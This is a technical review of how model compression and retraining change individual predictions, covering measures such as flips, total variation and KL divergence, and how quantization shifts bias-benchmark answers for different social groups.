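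Slice discovery looks for groups of similar images on which a model fails. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. Some methods cluster the failures by visual similarity, and then a person or a captioning model describes each cluster. Others have a large image-and-text model tag every picture with visual attributes, then search for combinations of tags with many errors. Both give an inspector groups instead of a list of separate images, which could make a pattern such as "men with gray hair" easier to notice. But both need target labels to identify the failures, and they can miss a group if the clustering or tagging model doesn't represent its defining trait.

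| Selector | Models needed | Target labels needed? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal flips or taxicab distance | Two populations | No | Only the predicted labels |
| One model's uncertainty | One | No | The model's scores |
| Variance of gradients | Snapshots from one training run | No | Access to the model's internals |
| Slice discovery | One | Yes | A second model to group or tag images |
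| List of the model's mistakes | One | Yes | Only the predicted labels |

Recent benchmarks mostly compare slice-discovery methods with one another. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses 886 test cases with known weak spots, some built from CelebA. *CB-SLICE* (2026) counts how many of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered group belong to the hidden group, a measure that would work equally well for a list of flagged images. For selectors that rank single images, *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) compares how much difficulty scores, such as variance of gradients, change between training runs. This tests whether the scores are reliable, not whether they find harmed groups. The closest comparison on CelebA is still by LaBonte and colleagues, who found that a list of confident mistakes beat both disagreement lists at finding blond men. They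 did not test pruned populations.

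## Compressed language models: changed answers against distribution distances

Training 30 copies of a large language model would cost far too much for an audit, so studies of these models usually compare one trained model with one compressed copy of it. With no votes to count, researchers use the models' probabilities instead. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. For a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options.

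The scores are calculated as before, with probabilities in place of vote shares. Suppose a model screens job applications by answering "yes" or "no". After compression, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.52 to 0.49 for one applicant and from 0.95 to 0.60 for another. Total variation is 0.03 for the first applicant and 0.35 for the second, but only the first applicant's most probable answer changes. If the software always picks the most probable answer, compression changes only the first applicant's result. If it samples its answer from the probabilities, as chatbots often do, the second applicant's chance of rejection rises by 35 percentage points.

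Unlike a vote share, a probability of 0.95 measures only one model's confidence, and a retrained model might be just as confident in the opposite answer.

Comparing a model with its own compressed copy avoids the noise of retraining, but some noise remains. When Felicio moved a simulated 4-bit model to the software that would run it in production, the top token changed at 2 of 1,024 positions, about as often as when an uncompressed model switched software. Models also often store their scores so coarsely that the two leading tokens can tie exactly. They tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, and any small disturbance can break a tie either way.

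In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a score of each kind for compressed versions of BERT, an early language model. "Label loyalty" measures how closely a compressed model's labels match the original's, and "probability loyalty" measures how closely its probabilities match.

### Stable accuracy, changed answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft Research, was the first large study of changed answers. The team used six methods to quantize five chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights, then tested them on seven tasks. Accuracy usually stayed within about 2 percentage points of the baseline, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

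The 13.6% comes from an 8-bit version of Llama2-7B, which lost 2.36 points of accuracy on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. A 4-bit version of Llama2-13B is a clearer case of hidden change, since its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points while 6.36% of its answers switched.

Switches were more common when the model had to write out a solution, where one changed token early on can alter everything after it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-bit version of Llama2-70B solved 54.3% and the baseline solved 54.6%, but 14.3% of the results changed between right and wrong.

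Dutta and colleagues call these switches "flips". They count only changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so computing flips requires target labels. A modal flip is any change of label, so it doesn't require them. The two counts are identical when there are only two labels, but with four options an answer can also change from one wrong option to another. Dutta and colleagues exclude these changes, partly because users may care less about them. Including them raises the figure for the 8-bit Llama2-7B from 13.62% to 20.93%.

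Dutta and colleagues say in their text that one 4-bit method produces 8–16% flips on MMLU, but their tables show 5.7–10.9% under their own definition, which excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes gives 8.1–16.6%. An auditor without target labels can compute only the broader count. That count may still suit an audit, since a move from one wrong diagnosis to a more dangerous one is a change for the worse.

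*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models with equal accuracy can differ widely in which questions they answer correctly. It defines correctness agreement as the share of questions that both models answer correctly. Measuring this also requires target labels. If both models have accuracy a, their correctness agreement can lie anywhere between 2a − 1 (or zero, if 2a − 1 is negative) and a. For two models with 60% accuracy, the range is 20% to 60%.

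The same bounds apply within a group of people, where accuracy may be much lower than average. The unpruned CelebA networks recognized about 37% of blond men. Two networks with that accuracy could recognize the same men, or two sets of men with no overlap. When accuracy on a group is this low, equal accuracy is very weak evidence that the same people receive correct answers from both networks.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

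Dutta and colleagues explain why compression changes nearly as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Their explanation uses the margin, here the gap in probability between the two leading options. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so they change more easily. For Llama2-13B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.72 when the model was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. The greater ease of changing wrong answers helps offset an effect of the four-option format, in which a right answer can change to any of three wrong options but a wrong answer has only one right option to move to.

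Their figures for the 4-bit Llama2-13B show how this works out. Of every 10,000 questions, the baseline answers about 5,350 correctly and 4,650 incorrectly. Compression changes 6.0% of the right answers and 14.6% of the wrong ones:

- About 325 right answers become wrong.
- About 680 wrong answers change, of which roughly 310 become right and 370 move to another wrong option.

The net loss is only about 15 questions. About 46% of the wrong answers that change become right, more than the one in three expected if the other three options were equally likely. This is presumably because the correct option is often the model's second choice.

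Random changes to a model's answers can make a harmed group look better off. Suppose a model with two possible answers is right about 40% of a group, and compression changes right and wrong answers at the same rate. Because more of the answers were wrong to begin with, compression corrects three for every two it makes wrong. In a group where the model is right 90% of the time, the same rate of change makes nine answers wrong for every one it corrects. An auditor who sees the gap between two groups shrink after compression should check whether the model has become better at the task or only more random.

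Dutta and colleagues also compared their flips with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over every token of every answer option. Across combinations of model and quantization method on MMLU, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.981, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The methods that changed the probabilities most almost always changed the most answers.

### Total variation as an estimate of changed tokens

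Felicio studied this relation on a larger scale, with 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations belong to nine families, including several kinds of quantization and pruning, the removal of whole layers, and random noise. Each copy and its baseline predicted the next token at every position in the same text. If each model had continued its own text, the two texts would have diverged after the first changed token, and later positions would not have been comparable.

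Felicio counts a flip wherever the most probable token changes. This token flip needs no target labels, so it is more like a modal flip than like the flips of Dutta and colleagues.

The share of positions with a token flip was close to the average total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. So if the average total variation is 0.04, about 4% of the top tokens have probably changed.

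A simplified case shows why the two numbers can match. Suppose only tokens A and B are possible at each position, and A's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Compression raises that probability by 0.04 wherever it is at most 0.96. Total variation is then 0.04 at nearly every position. The top token changes only where A's probability started between 0.46 and 0.50, which is 4% of positions.

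In real text, margins are spread less evenly, and tokens outside the leading pair also gain and lose probability. Felicio found that the uneven margins raise the ratio and the changes in other tokens lower it, so the two effects largely offset each other. The match is an observed regularity that the margin lemma does not guarantee.

Felicio also set criteria in advance for two more tests. On computer code, which the main study had not included, the median ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. In a test of three new models, 37 of 38 copies that used real compression software or came from public releases had ratios within the original range of 0.89 to 1.29. The ratio was less reliable for one of the new models, Mistral-Nemo, whose median on code fell to 0.91.

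KL divergence was a poorer guide when copies had different baselines or read different text. Felicio took pairs of copies whose rates of token flips differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure gave the lower value to the copy with more flips:

| Pairs compared | KL divergence wrong | Total variation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
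| Across models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

### How averaging distorts KL divergence

This happens because KL divergence gives extra weight to large changes before it is averaged over tokens. The example below illustrates this with two invented compressed models on 100 tokens. The KL values are in nats (like bits, but using the natural logarithm) and assume two tokens that start out about equally probable.

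1. For a small change at one token, doubling the amount of probability moved doubles total variation but roughly quadruples KL divergence. Moving 0.03 gives a KL divergence of about 0.0018, and moving 0.20 gives about 0.087.
2. Copy 1 moves 0.03 of probability at every token. Its average total variation is 0.03 and its average KL divergence is 0.0018.
3. Copy 2 moves 0.20 at ten tokens and nothing at the other 90. Its average total variation is 0.02 and its average KL divergence is 0.0087.
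4. If token flips follow total variation, copy 1 has about three flips and copy 2 about two. But KL divergence is nearly five times as high for copy 2, so it puts the copies in the wrong order.

Taking the square root at each token before averaging fixes this. It gives 0.042 for copy 1 and 0.030 for copy 2, close to the three-to-two ratio of their total variations. Taking the root after averaging does not fix it, because the average has already given the ten large changes extra weight.

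Texts differ in how evenly divergence is spread across tokens. In mathematical solutions, the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and a few uncertain ones account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the uncertainty is spread more evenly. Felicio measured this by dividing the average of the square roots of the token-level divergences by the square root of their average, which gives 1 when every token has the same divergence. Copy 1 would score 1 and copy 2 about 0.32. The median was 0.38 for GSM8K solutions and 0.75 for natural text, and this ratio accounted for 70% of the variation in how KL divergence converted into token flips. Copies of the same model spread divergence in similar ways on the same text, which is why KL divergence ranks them almost perfectly.

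Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness, because it too grows with the square of a small change. Across combinations of model and text, the number of token flips per unit of its square root varied 3.6-fold, compared with 4.0-fold for KL divergence and 1.33-fold for total variation. An auditor can still use Jensen–Shannon divergence to rank examples within a dataset, but shouldn't use its average to compare datasets.

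The square also makes improvements in KL divergence look larger than they are. Extra training to prepare one family of models for 4-bit storage cut their KL divergence to 29–57% of what ordinary quantization produced, but cut token flips only to 55–77%.

### Equal change can help or harm

Even an accurate count of changed tokens doesn't measure how much damage the changes do. On GSM8K, Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same rate of token flips. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. Wanda, which ranks weights by both their size and the strength of the signals they receive, raised it by 4.8 points.

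A token flip counts the same whether "so" becomes "thus" or 12 becomes 21, though only the second change would ruin a calculation. Felicio's method also returns the compressed model to the baseline's text at every position, so it can't measure how errors compound when the compressed model generates text on its own.

Nikolić and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to use KL divergence to choose among compressed models. They tested 28 versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across all versions, higher KL divergence correlated with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Most of this pattern came from badly damaged versions. Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions closest to the baseline, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

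They defined "close to the baseline" partly by where the correlation lost significance, so that result is somewhat circular. But when they selected the versions that kept at least 99% of the baseline's score, the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. Each group had about 20 versions, so a modest relation could still exist.

In the original near-baseline groups, KL divergence tracked the number of answers that changed between right and wrong, with correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. This fits the correlation of 0.981 that Dutta and colleagues reported. KL divergence is a fairly good guide to how many answers changed, but among lightly compressed models it is a poor guide to whether the changes were improvements.

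Felicio's ratio also breaks down when the distance and the decision concern different things. Qamar and colleagues measured total variation at the first token after a question, but chose each answer by the probability of its full text. On PIQA, a test of practical common sense with two options per question, they obtained these results for 4-bit models:

| Model and 4-bit method | Total variation | Answers that switched between right and wrong | Switches per unit of total variation |
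|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B, uniform precision | 0.560 | 4.84% | 0.09 |
| Teuken-7B, mixed precision | 0.136 | 3.43% | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B, mixed precision | 0.009 | 3.26% | 3.6 |

Compression can change how a model begins its reply without changing which answer is most probable. It can also leave the beginning unchanged but alter the probabilities of the full answers. An auditor should therefore measure the distance between the original and compressed models' probabilities for the answers that determine the decision, such as "yes" and "no" for a job application.

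Counting changed answers has a limitation too, because it misses errors that every version of a model shares. On a set of true-or-false reading questions, two small models in the same study answered "True" every time, at every level of compression. A list of changed answers would have been empty, even though 37.8% of the answers were wrong.

### Ranking examples instead of methods

Most of these results compare compression methods. Each data point in the 0.981 correlation is one compressed model's average over a whole test. An auditor usually has a single compressed model and wants to know which of its thousands of answers to inspect, which a strong correlation between averages does not show.

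For example, suppose mild compression changes 1% of answers and produces an average KL divergence of 0.01, while severe compression changes 10% and produces an average of 0.10. The share of changed answers and the average divergence rise together across the two models. But within each model, the questions whose answers changed could have the same KL divergence as the others, and ranking questions by divergence would then be no better at finding changed answers than drawing questions at random.

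The relation is likely to be weaker among individual questions, because whether an answer changes also depends on its margin. As with the two job applicants, a ranking by distance can place a large shift that left a wide-margin answer unchanged above a small shift that reversed a close one.

Nikolić and colleagues tested KL divergence on individual prompts, using programming problems and five lightly compressed Qwen models. Within each model, the typical divergence was only 8% to 22% higher on the problems it failed than on those it passed. They also compared pairs of compressed models on problems that only one of the two solved. Across five such pairings, the model with the lower divergence was the successful one only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly below chance.

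Programming may be an especially hard case for the measure, because many different programs can solve the same problem. The test also measured whether high divergence identifies failures, including those the baseline shared. An audit could still use the ranking to find answers that compression changed, but this result gives little reason to expect mostly mistakes at the top of the list.

The ranking of individual texts seems to be stable from one quantization method to another. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized four models with 7 to 70 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits, and scored 10,000 web texts by how much less probable each became, on average per token. This score needs no human labels, because the correct next token is already in the text. Unlike a distance, it can be negative, when the compressed model predicts the text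 better than the original did. In a poster on the same work, Chang and colleagues list KL divergence as a second measure of a text's error.

Across 50 pairs of methods, the scores had an average correlation of 0.82. The methods' lists of the worst-affected 10% of texts also overlapped heavily. The average overlap implies that two lists of 1,000 texts would share about 675, compared with about 100 by chance. An auditor might therefore need only one compressed copy to find the texts that quantization disturbs most. The comparison did not include pruning or retraining, however, and on CelebA different kinds of variants produced very different lists.

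Chang and colleagues could also predict much of the ranking from the uncompressed model. A language model passes a running internal signal from layer to layer. The weaker this signal was near the output, the more compression tended to hurt the model's performance on a text, with average correlations between −0.66 and −0.80 for the four models at 3 bits. They attribute this to a rescaling step inside each layer, which often makes the weaker signals stronger than those of other texts, and to stronger signals magnifying the rounding errors in the weights. As with the uncertainty scores for CelebA, an auditor might get much of the ranking without compressing anything, although this method requires access to the model's internals.

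A stable list is useful for an audit only if it helps an inspector find a harmed group, and none of these studies tests whether it does. A test would need texts or questions with group labels that the ranking does not use, and, for comparison, a list of the examples where the baseline's decision was closest.

The closest evidence is about rare subjects, and it is discouraging. Chang and colleagues found that the worst-affected texts covered diverse topics, so an inspector might see no common theme. Quantization also affected rare examples less than common ones, the opposite of what the audit method assumes, on both the web texts and a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. This may partly be a floor effect, since a model that seldom answers questions about obscure people correctly has few right answers to lose. Even so, a list of the largest changes would tend to leave out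 the people about whom the model was already wrong.

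## Bias benchmarks on quantized language models: which social groups are affected

Bias benchmarks for language models record which social group each question concerns, so researchers can see for which groups compression changes the model's answers. Most of these studies use the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, give the example of a man and a woman at an engineering event. If a question asks which of them is the engineer and the text gives no evidence, the right answer is "unknown", and choosing the man may reflect a stereotype.

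Early studies of compression and bias disagreed with one another. A 2023 comparison by Ramesh and others tested 8-bit versions of BERT and two related models and got mixed results, according to *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026). Hua and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using 13 bias datasets with about 86,000 questions. They tested five quantized versions of each of 10 chat models, one with 8-bit weights and four with 4-bit weights. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

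Nine of the datasets have fixed answer options. For these, Hua and colleagues treated the model's answer as the option whose tokens had the highest average probability. Every question therefore has an answer both before and after quantization, whereas some earlier studies dropped replies that their software couldn't interpret. The other four datasets ask for free text, which an automatic judge, LLaMA Guard 3, classified as safe or unsafe.

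### Why a bias score can stay the same

Hua and colleagues tested whether the changes in bias scores after quantization could be due to chance. They swapped the original and quantized models' answers to each question at random, which wouldn't matter if quantization made no difference, then recalculated the change in the bias score. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted a real change as significant if few of the simulated changes were as large. 17.8% of the changes were significant, or 11.4% after correcting for the number of tests. These changes were about as likely to be improvements as deteriorations.

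Even where the overall score did not change significantly, 13–14% of individual answers switched between biased and unbiased on BBQ and on IAT, a word-association test. On FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations, 21% switched.

The formula for the BBQ score shows how this can happen. Let S be the number of answers that follow the stereotype, A the number that go against it by choosing the other person, and N the total including "unknown". The score multiplies the share of answers that name a person by the imbalance between the two kinds:

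score = (S + A)/N × (2S/(S + A) − 1) = (S − A)/N

Suppose a model gives 550 stereotyped and 450 anti-stereotyped answers to 1,000 questions, for a score of 0.10. If quantization flips 70 answers in each direction, 14% of the answers change but the score stays at 0.10.

In this example the model never gives the correct answer, "unknown", and Hua and colleagues note that the real models gave it almost no probability on BBQ. Most of the changed answers must therefore have switched from one person to the other. Nearly all of them count as moves between biased and unbiased, so a guess that happens to go against the stereotype apparently counts as unbiased.

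### Uncertain answers change most often

Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the option probabilities, scaled to run from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even spread. Answers above 0.66 changed 10–21% of the time on seven of the eight datasets that had any such answers. Answers below 0.33 changed at most 1% of the time, except on BBQ. These four datasets show how much the pattern varies:

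| Dataset | High uncertainty | Medium uncertainty | Low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 22% of answers, 21% changed | 70% of answers, 12% changed | 8% of answers, 6% changed |
| BiasLens-Choices | 29% of answers, 18% changed | 23% of answers, 6% changed | 47% of answers, 0% changed |
| IAT | 99% of answers, 17% changed | 1% of answers, 5% changed | None |
| SocialStigmaQA | None | None | 100% of answers, 0% changed |

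An auditor who inspected only the high-uncertainty answers would see about four fifths of the changes on BiasLens-Choices, where the model plays a member of a social group, but only about a third on BBQ. On IAT, the auditor would have to inspect nearly all the answers.

The poor result on BBQ is partly due to how entropy is scaled for three options. If a model gives each of the two people a probability of one half and "unknown" zero, it has no preference between the people, but its scaled entropy is only log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, which falls in the medium band. The margin between its top two probabilities would be zero, so a ranking by margin would place the answer among the most uncertain.

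To test whether uncertainty causes answers to change, Hua and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the smallest of their models, on half of a set of 5,322 BBQ questions. One kind of tuning taught it to prefer the "unknown" answer to the stereotyped one, which lowered its uncertainty. Another pushed the probabilities of the two answers closer together. After quantization to 4 bits, the models with more uncertainty changed more of their answers, as the margin lemma gave reason to expect. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may have altered other properties of the model.

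In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) also found that changes were concentrated where the original model was unsure. They studied two models built to choose from a fixed list, such as 77 possible intentions of a bank customer.

If uncertainty predicts the changes this well, an auditor might not need a quantized copy. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested this for errors rather than for harm to groups. Khan and T ran Qwen3-0.6B at 8 bits and at several lower precisions on 8,398 multiple-choice questions, then ranked a held-out half by how likely each 8-bit answer was to be wrong. Entropy alone ranked a wrong answer above a right one 68.2% of the time, and the best measure of disagreement between two precisions did so 68.4% of the time, a difference well within sampling error. Asking the 8-bit model again with the options in a different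 order worked better, at 73.2%.

Severe compression made disagreement a misleading sign of error. The 3-bit copies answered almost at random, so they disagreed most with the answers the 8-bit model was confident about, which were more often right. Ranking answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence put a wrong answer above a right one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance.

### Reading the results by group

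For each group, Hua and colleagues subtracted the share of answers that became unbiased from the share that became biased. A positive number means biased answers became more common. The table gives some of their BBQ results, with the total share of answers that changed in either direction.

| Group | Quantized models | Questions | Answers that moved | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short people | All 50 | 64 | 9.4% | −1.1 |
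| Men | All 50 | 732 | 16.1% | +1.6 |
| Catholics | All 50 | 40 | 14.9% | +3.4 |
| Short people | Five versions of Qwen 2.5 14B | 64 | 25.9% | −10.3 |
| Nigerians | Five versions of Qwen 2.5 14B | 40 | 27.0% | +11.0 |
| Men | One 4-bit Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 732 | 39.1% | +18.6 |
| Women | One 4-bit Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1,664 | 35.0% | +17.0 |

The body of the paper shows that the two extremes in its abstract, an improvement of 14.1 points for one group and a deterioration of 18.6 for another, come from different models. The improvement was for short people in a 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 14B, and the deterioration was for men in a 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The introduction wrongly describes a range of this size as occurring "within the same model", and the discussion repeats the mistake by claiming a 33-point difference within one model. Averaged over the five versions of the 14B model, the gap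 between short people and Nigerians is about 21 points.

The improvement for short people is also weak evidence. With 64 questions, 14.1% is a net change of nine answers. If a quarter of the answers change, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse, chance typically produces a net change of about 6 percentage points. Across hundreds of combinations of group and model, some changes near 14 percentage points are to be expected.

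Chance can't explain the rise in biased answers about men, which was measured on 732 questions and has a 95% interval of 15.4 to 22.1 points. But biased answers about women rose by almost as much in the same model, and the two intervals overlap. Quantization made this model more biased about both sexes, which is a serious problem but not evidence of uneven treatment of men and women.

The appendix has more extreme numbers from small samples. On FMT10K, which has 61 questions about pansexual people, biased replies about this group fell by 53 points in one 4-bit version of Ministral 8B and rose by 61 points in one of LLaMA 3.2 1B. If the judge's labels are right, both changes are too large to be sampling error. In another free-text dataset, one model's result for Asian people is a rise of 68 points, with an interval from 0 to 100. This calculation probably used only a handful of answers, because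 the 60 questions the table lists for this group would give a much narrower interval.

Averaged over all 50 models, similar shares of the answers about a given group became biased and unbiased. For men, about 8.9% of answers became biased and 7.2% became unbiased.

### How far to trust the automatic judges

The 21% figure for FMT10K depends on LLaMA Guard's labels. A graduate student checked LLaMA Guard on the other three free-text datasets, but not on FMT10K, by labeling 400 replies without seeing its labels. When LLaMA Guard labeled a pair of replies as differing in safety, the student agreed 64% of the time. Agreement was 85–90% on the two parts of CEB-Conversation, but only 40–55% on BiasLens-GenWhy and the two parts of CEB-Continuation.

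Hua and colleagues call the reported rates upper bounds for the datasets where the judge was least precise. That would be true if the judge's only mistakes were false alarms, but the student also found a change in 12% of the pairs that the judge considered unchanged. If the overall figures applied to FMT10K, the judge would have correctly found changes in about 13% of all pairs and missed them in another 9%. The true rate would then be about 23%, close to the reported 21%, but more than a third of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. So the judge could estimate the overall rate of change fairly well and still produce a poor list of pairs to inspect.

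Whether compression appears to increase stereotyping can also depend on the judge model. In *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), a small judge model found stereotypes in 4.2% of a 4-bit model's free-text answers and 7.8% of a 1-bit model's, almost twice the rate. A larger, independent judge model found them in 23.8% and 26.6% of the same answers, rates that were much higher but nearly the same for both models.

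### Moderate and extreme quantization

Hua and colleagues tested nothing below 4 bits, but three other studies tested models at about 3 bits or fewer. They measured different outcomes, and each found some of its strongest effects at these lower bit widths. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven kinds of quantization on four models with 8 or 14 billion weights, using benchmarks on gender, race and religion. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three models 12,148 BBQ questions whose correct answer was always "unknown". Ferrara gave compressed versions of two models with 27 and 31 billion weights an article opening that contained a stereotype, and measured how often they challenged, corrected or declined it instead of continuing the article.

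| Study | 8 bits | About 4 bits | About 3 bits or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues: bias scores that changed significantly | 2% | 9–13% | Not tested |
| Marcuzzi and colleagues: stereotypes and unfairness | Mostly near the original | Mixed | Some of the largest increases |
| Rath and Maliakkal: unbiased questions that became biased | 0.1–0.9% | 2.2–5.6% | 6–21% |
| Ferrara: rebuttals of stereotypes | Little change | Little change | Down 25–54 points |

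Hua and colleagues found many changed answers at 4 bits. Ferrara's 4-bit result is consistent with this because it is an average, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits per weight, so the point at which rebuttals start to disappear is unknown.

The 8-bit results need to be compared with ordinary software noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted identical copies of the same model and found that up to 22 of 2,400 decisions (0.92%) changed. Quantizing to 8 bits changed 21 to 51 decisions, and quantizing to 4 bits changed 84 to 139. Most restarts changed few decisions or none, but an auditor should still repeat the measurement if an original and its 8-bit copy differ on under 1% of decisions.

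Chance also accounts for some of the new stereotyped answers in Rath and Maliakkal's figures. They asked each question five times, with random variation in the answers, and called a question unbiased if the original model never gave the stereotyped answer. A model with a 5% chance of giving that answer would avoid it in all five attempts 77% of the time, then give it at least once in five new attempts 23% of the time, even without compression. A second run of the original model would have measured this effect. It must be small, though, because the 8-bit versions produced new stereotyped answers on less than 1% of questions, well below the 3-bit results. The share of stereotyped answers rose most for socioeconomic status, by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

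Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization usually affected social groups in similar ways. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, the gap in accuracy between male and female pronouns generally changed by less than 3 points. The exception was BBQ, where bias rose for religion in the two models trained to reason step by step, and for both gender and religion in the other two.

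The results of Marcuzzi and colleagues look less uneven than those of Hua and colleagues, but Marcuzzi and colleagues mainly compared averages for large groups, while Hua and colleagues listed the most extreme results among many groups, some with only 32 questions. Any real uneven effects in small groups could disappear from the averages.

Individual results in Marcuzzi and colleagues' study were also erratic. One 3-bit method raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's BBQ bias score from 3.8 to 13.0 but left Qwen2.5-14B at 2.2. All three 8-bit versions of the LLaMA model scored significantly higher than the original, at 5.3 to 5.9, so 8-bit quantization does not keep every model near its original score. On an income-prediction test with only 200 prompts, the LLaMA model's gap between men and women in favorable predictions was 6.1 points originally, 0.2 with a 4-bit method, and 13.8 with the 8-bit version of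 the same method.

### Fewer biased answers can mean fewer answers

Paxton and colleagues compared 10 models with five quantized versions of each on BBQ, including questions whose text identifies the right person. In 26 of the 50 comparisons, quantization reduced the share of biased answers. In 20 of those 26, the model also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. The largest reduction was 15.1 points, in an 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B, but these "unknown" answers rose by 16 points and accuracy barely changed.

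Rath and Maliakkal found the opposite. Their models chose "unknown" less often as precision fell, from 76.4% of answers at the original precision to 63.1% at 3 bits. So quantization can make a model abstain more or less often, and either change could look like a change in fairness if the bias score doesn't account for abstention.

In most comparisons, the direction of the effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. Paxton and colleagues phrased the task in five ways, and the share of biased answers moved in the same direction under all five in 14 of the 50 comparisons. If each direction were a coin toss, about three would have agreed by chance, so some effects are consistent.

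Free-text answers can have other outcomes that a bias score can misrepresent. At 2.8 bits, Ferrara's Qwen model gave fewer rebuttals mainly because it repeated the opening instead of replying. A 1-bit model built from Qwen wrote replies, but its share of answers endorsing the stereotype rose from 7.7% to 28.1%. It still refused 98.8% of plainly harmful requests, so a standard safety check would not have revealed the problem.

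### A test of whether flags find the groups

These studies show that quantization can change many answers without changing the overall score, and that the effects sometimes differ between groups. This supports inspecting disagreements. But the researchers sorted their results using existing group labels, and none tested whether a person could use an unlabeled list of disagreements to discover which groups were affected.

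The same data would allow that test. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the group in each prompt for three of the datasets that lacked this information, and released the labels. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Give the original and quantized models the questions as written, because their answers depend on the groups named. Keep the group labels out of the data used for ranking.
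2. Use the labels and correct answers on half of the questions to determine which groups received more biased answers after quantization. Keep near-identical questions in the same half.
3. Rank the other half by disagreement, using changed answers and total variation. Make lists of equal length from the original model's smallest margins and from random questions.
4. Restore the labels and measure each list's precision and recall for the harmed groups.
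5. Show the lists to inspectors with the group names masked, then unmasked, and ask what the questions have in common. With the names visible, the task is easier than in most real audits, where a record may not mention the person's group.

The list from the original model's margins is essential, given that Khan and T found no advantage for disagreement over uncertainty in finding errors.

Published figures suggest that a few groups would likely dominate a list of changed answers, which would make the list harder to use. For the tuning experiment, Hua and colleagues chose six groups whose answers changed especially often or especially rarely under a 4-bit method, with rates from 1.5% for old people to 12.3% for men. Based on their question counts, a list of all the changed answers would contain about 340 questions. About 85% of these would concern men, women or transgender women, who account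 for only half of all the questions tested. Old people and disabled people would make up 8% of the list but 30% of the questions tested.

Such a list would direct an inspector to gender even if the harm occurred elsewhere. In the BBQ averages, answers about men changed more often than answers about Catholics (16.1% against 14.9%), but the net increase in biased answers was twice as large for Catholics. The sample of 40 questions about Catholics is too small to establish that difference firmly. Still, a recovery test should score a list by how well it finds the groups that were harmed rather than the groups whose answers changed most.

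## Retrained models: disagreement without compression

An auditor can also make variants without compression, by retraining the same kind of model from a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), training it on a different sample of the data, or training a different type of model. Researchers have studied disagreement among such models since at least 2016, often using records that include people's sex or race. This work gives more direct evidence on whether unstable predictions concentrate in particular groups.

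### Predictive multiplicity and churn

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, defined predictive multiplicity by first defining a set of near-equally accurate models. If h₀ is the baseline, R(h) is a model's error rate on the training data and ε is a small tolerance, the set is:

S = {h : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε}

Later papers call this the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. A problem has predictive multiplicity if some model in the set disagrees with the baseline about at least one example. Marx and colleagues measure its severity by ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share for whom any single model in the set disagrees with the baseline.

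Their smallest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination of answers. The correct label is "yes" for people with exactly one of the features and "no" for everyone else. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and applies a cutoff, can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four linear classifiers reach this maximum of 75% accuracy, and each gets a different combination wrong. Any two disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everyone's prediction depends on which classifier the developer picks.

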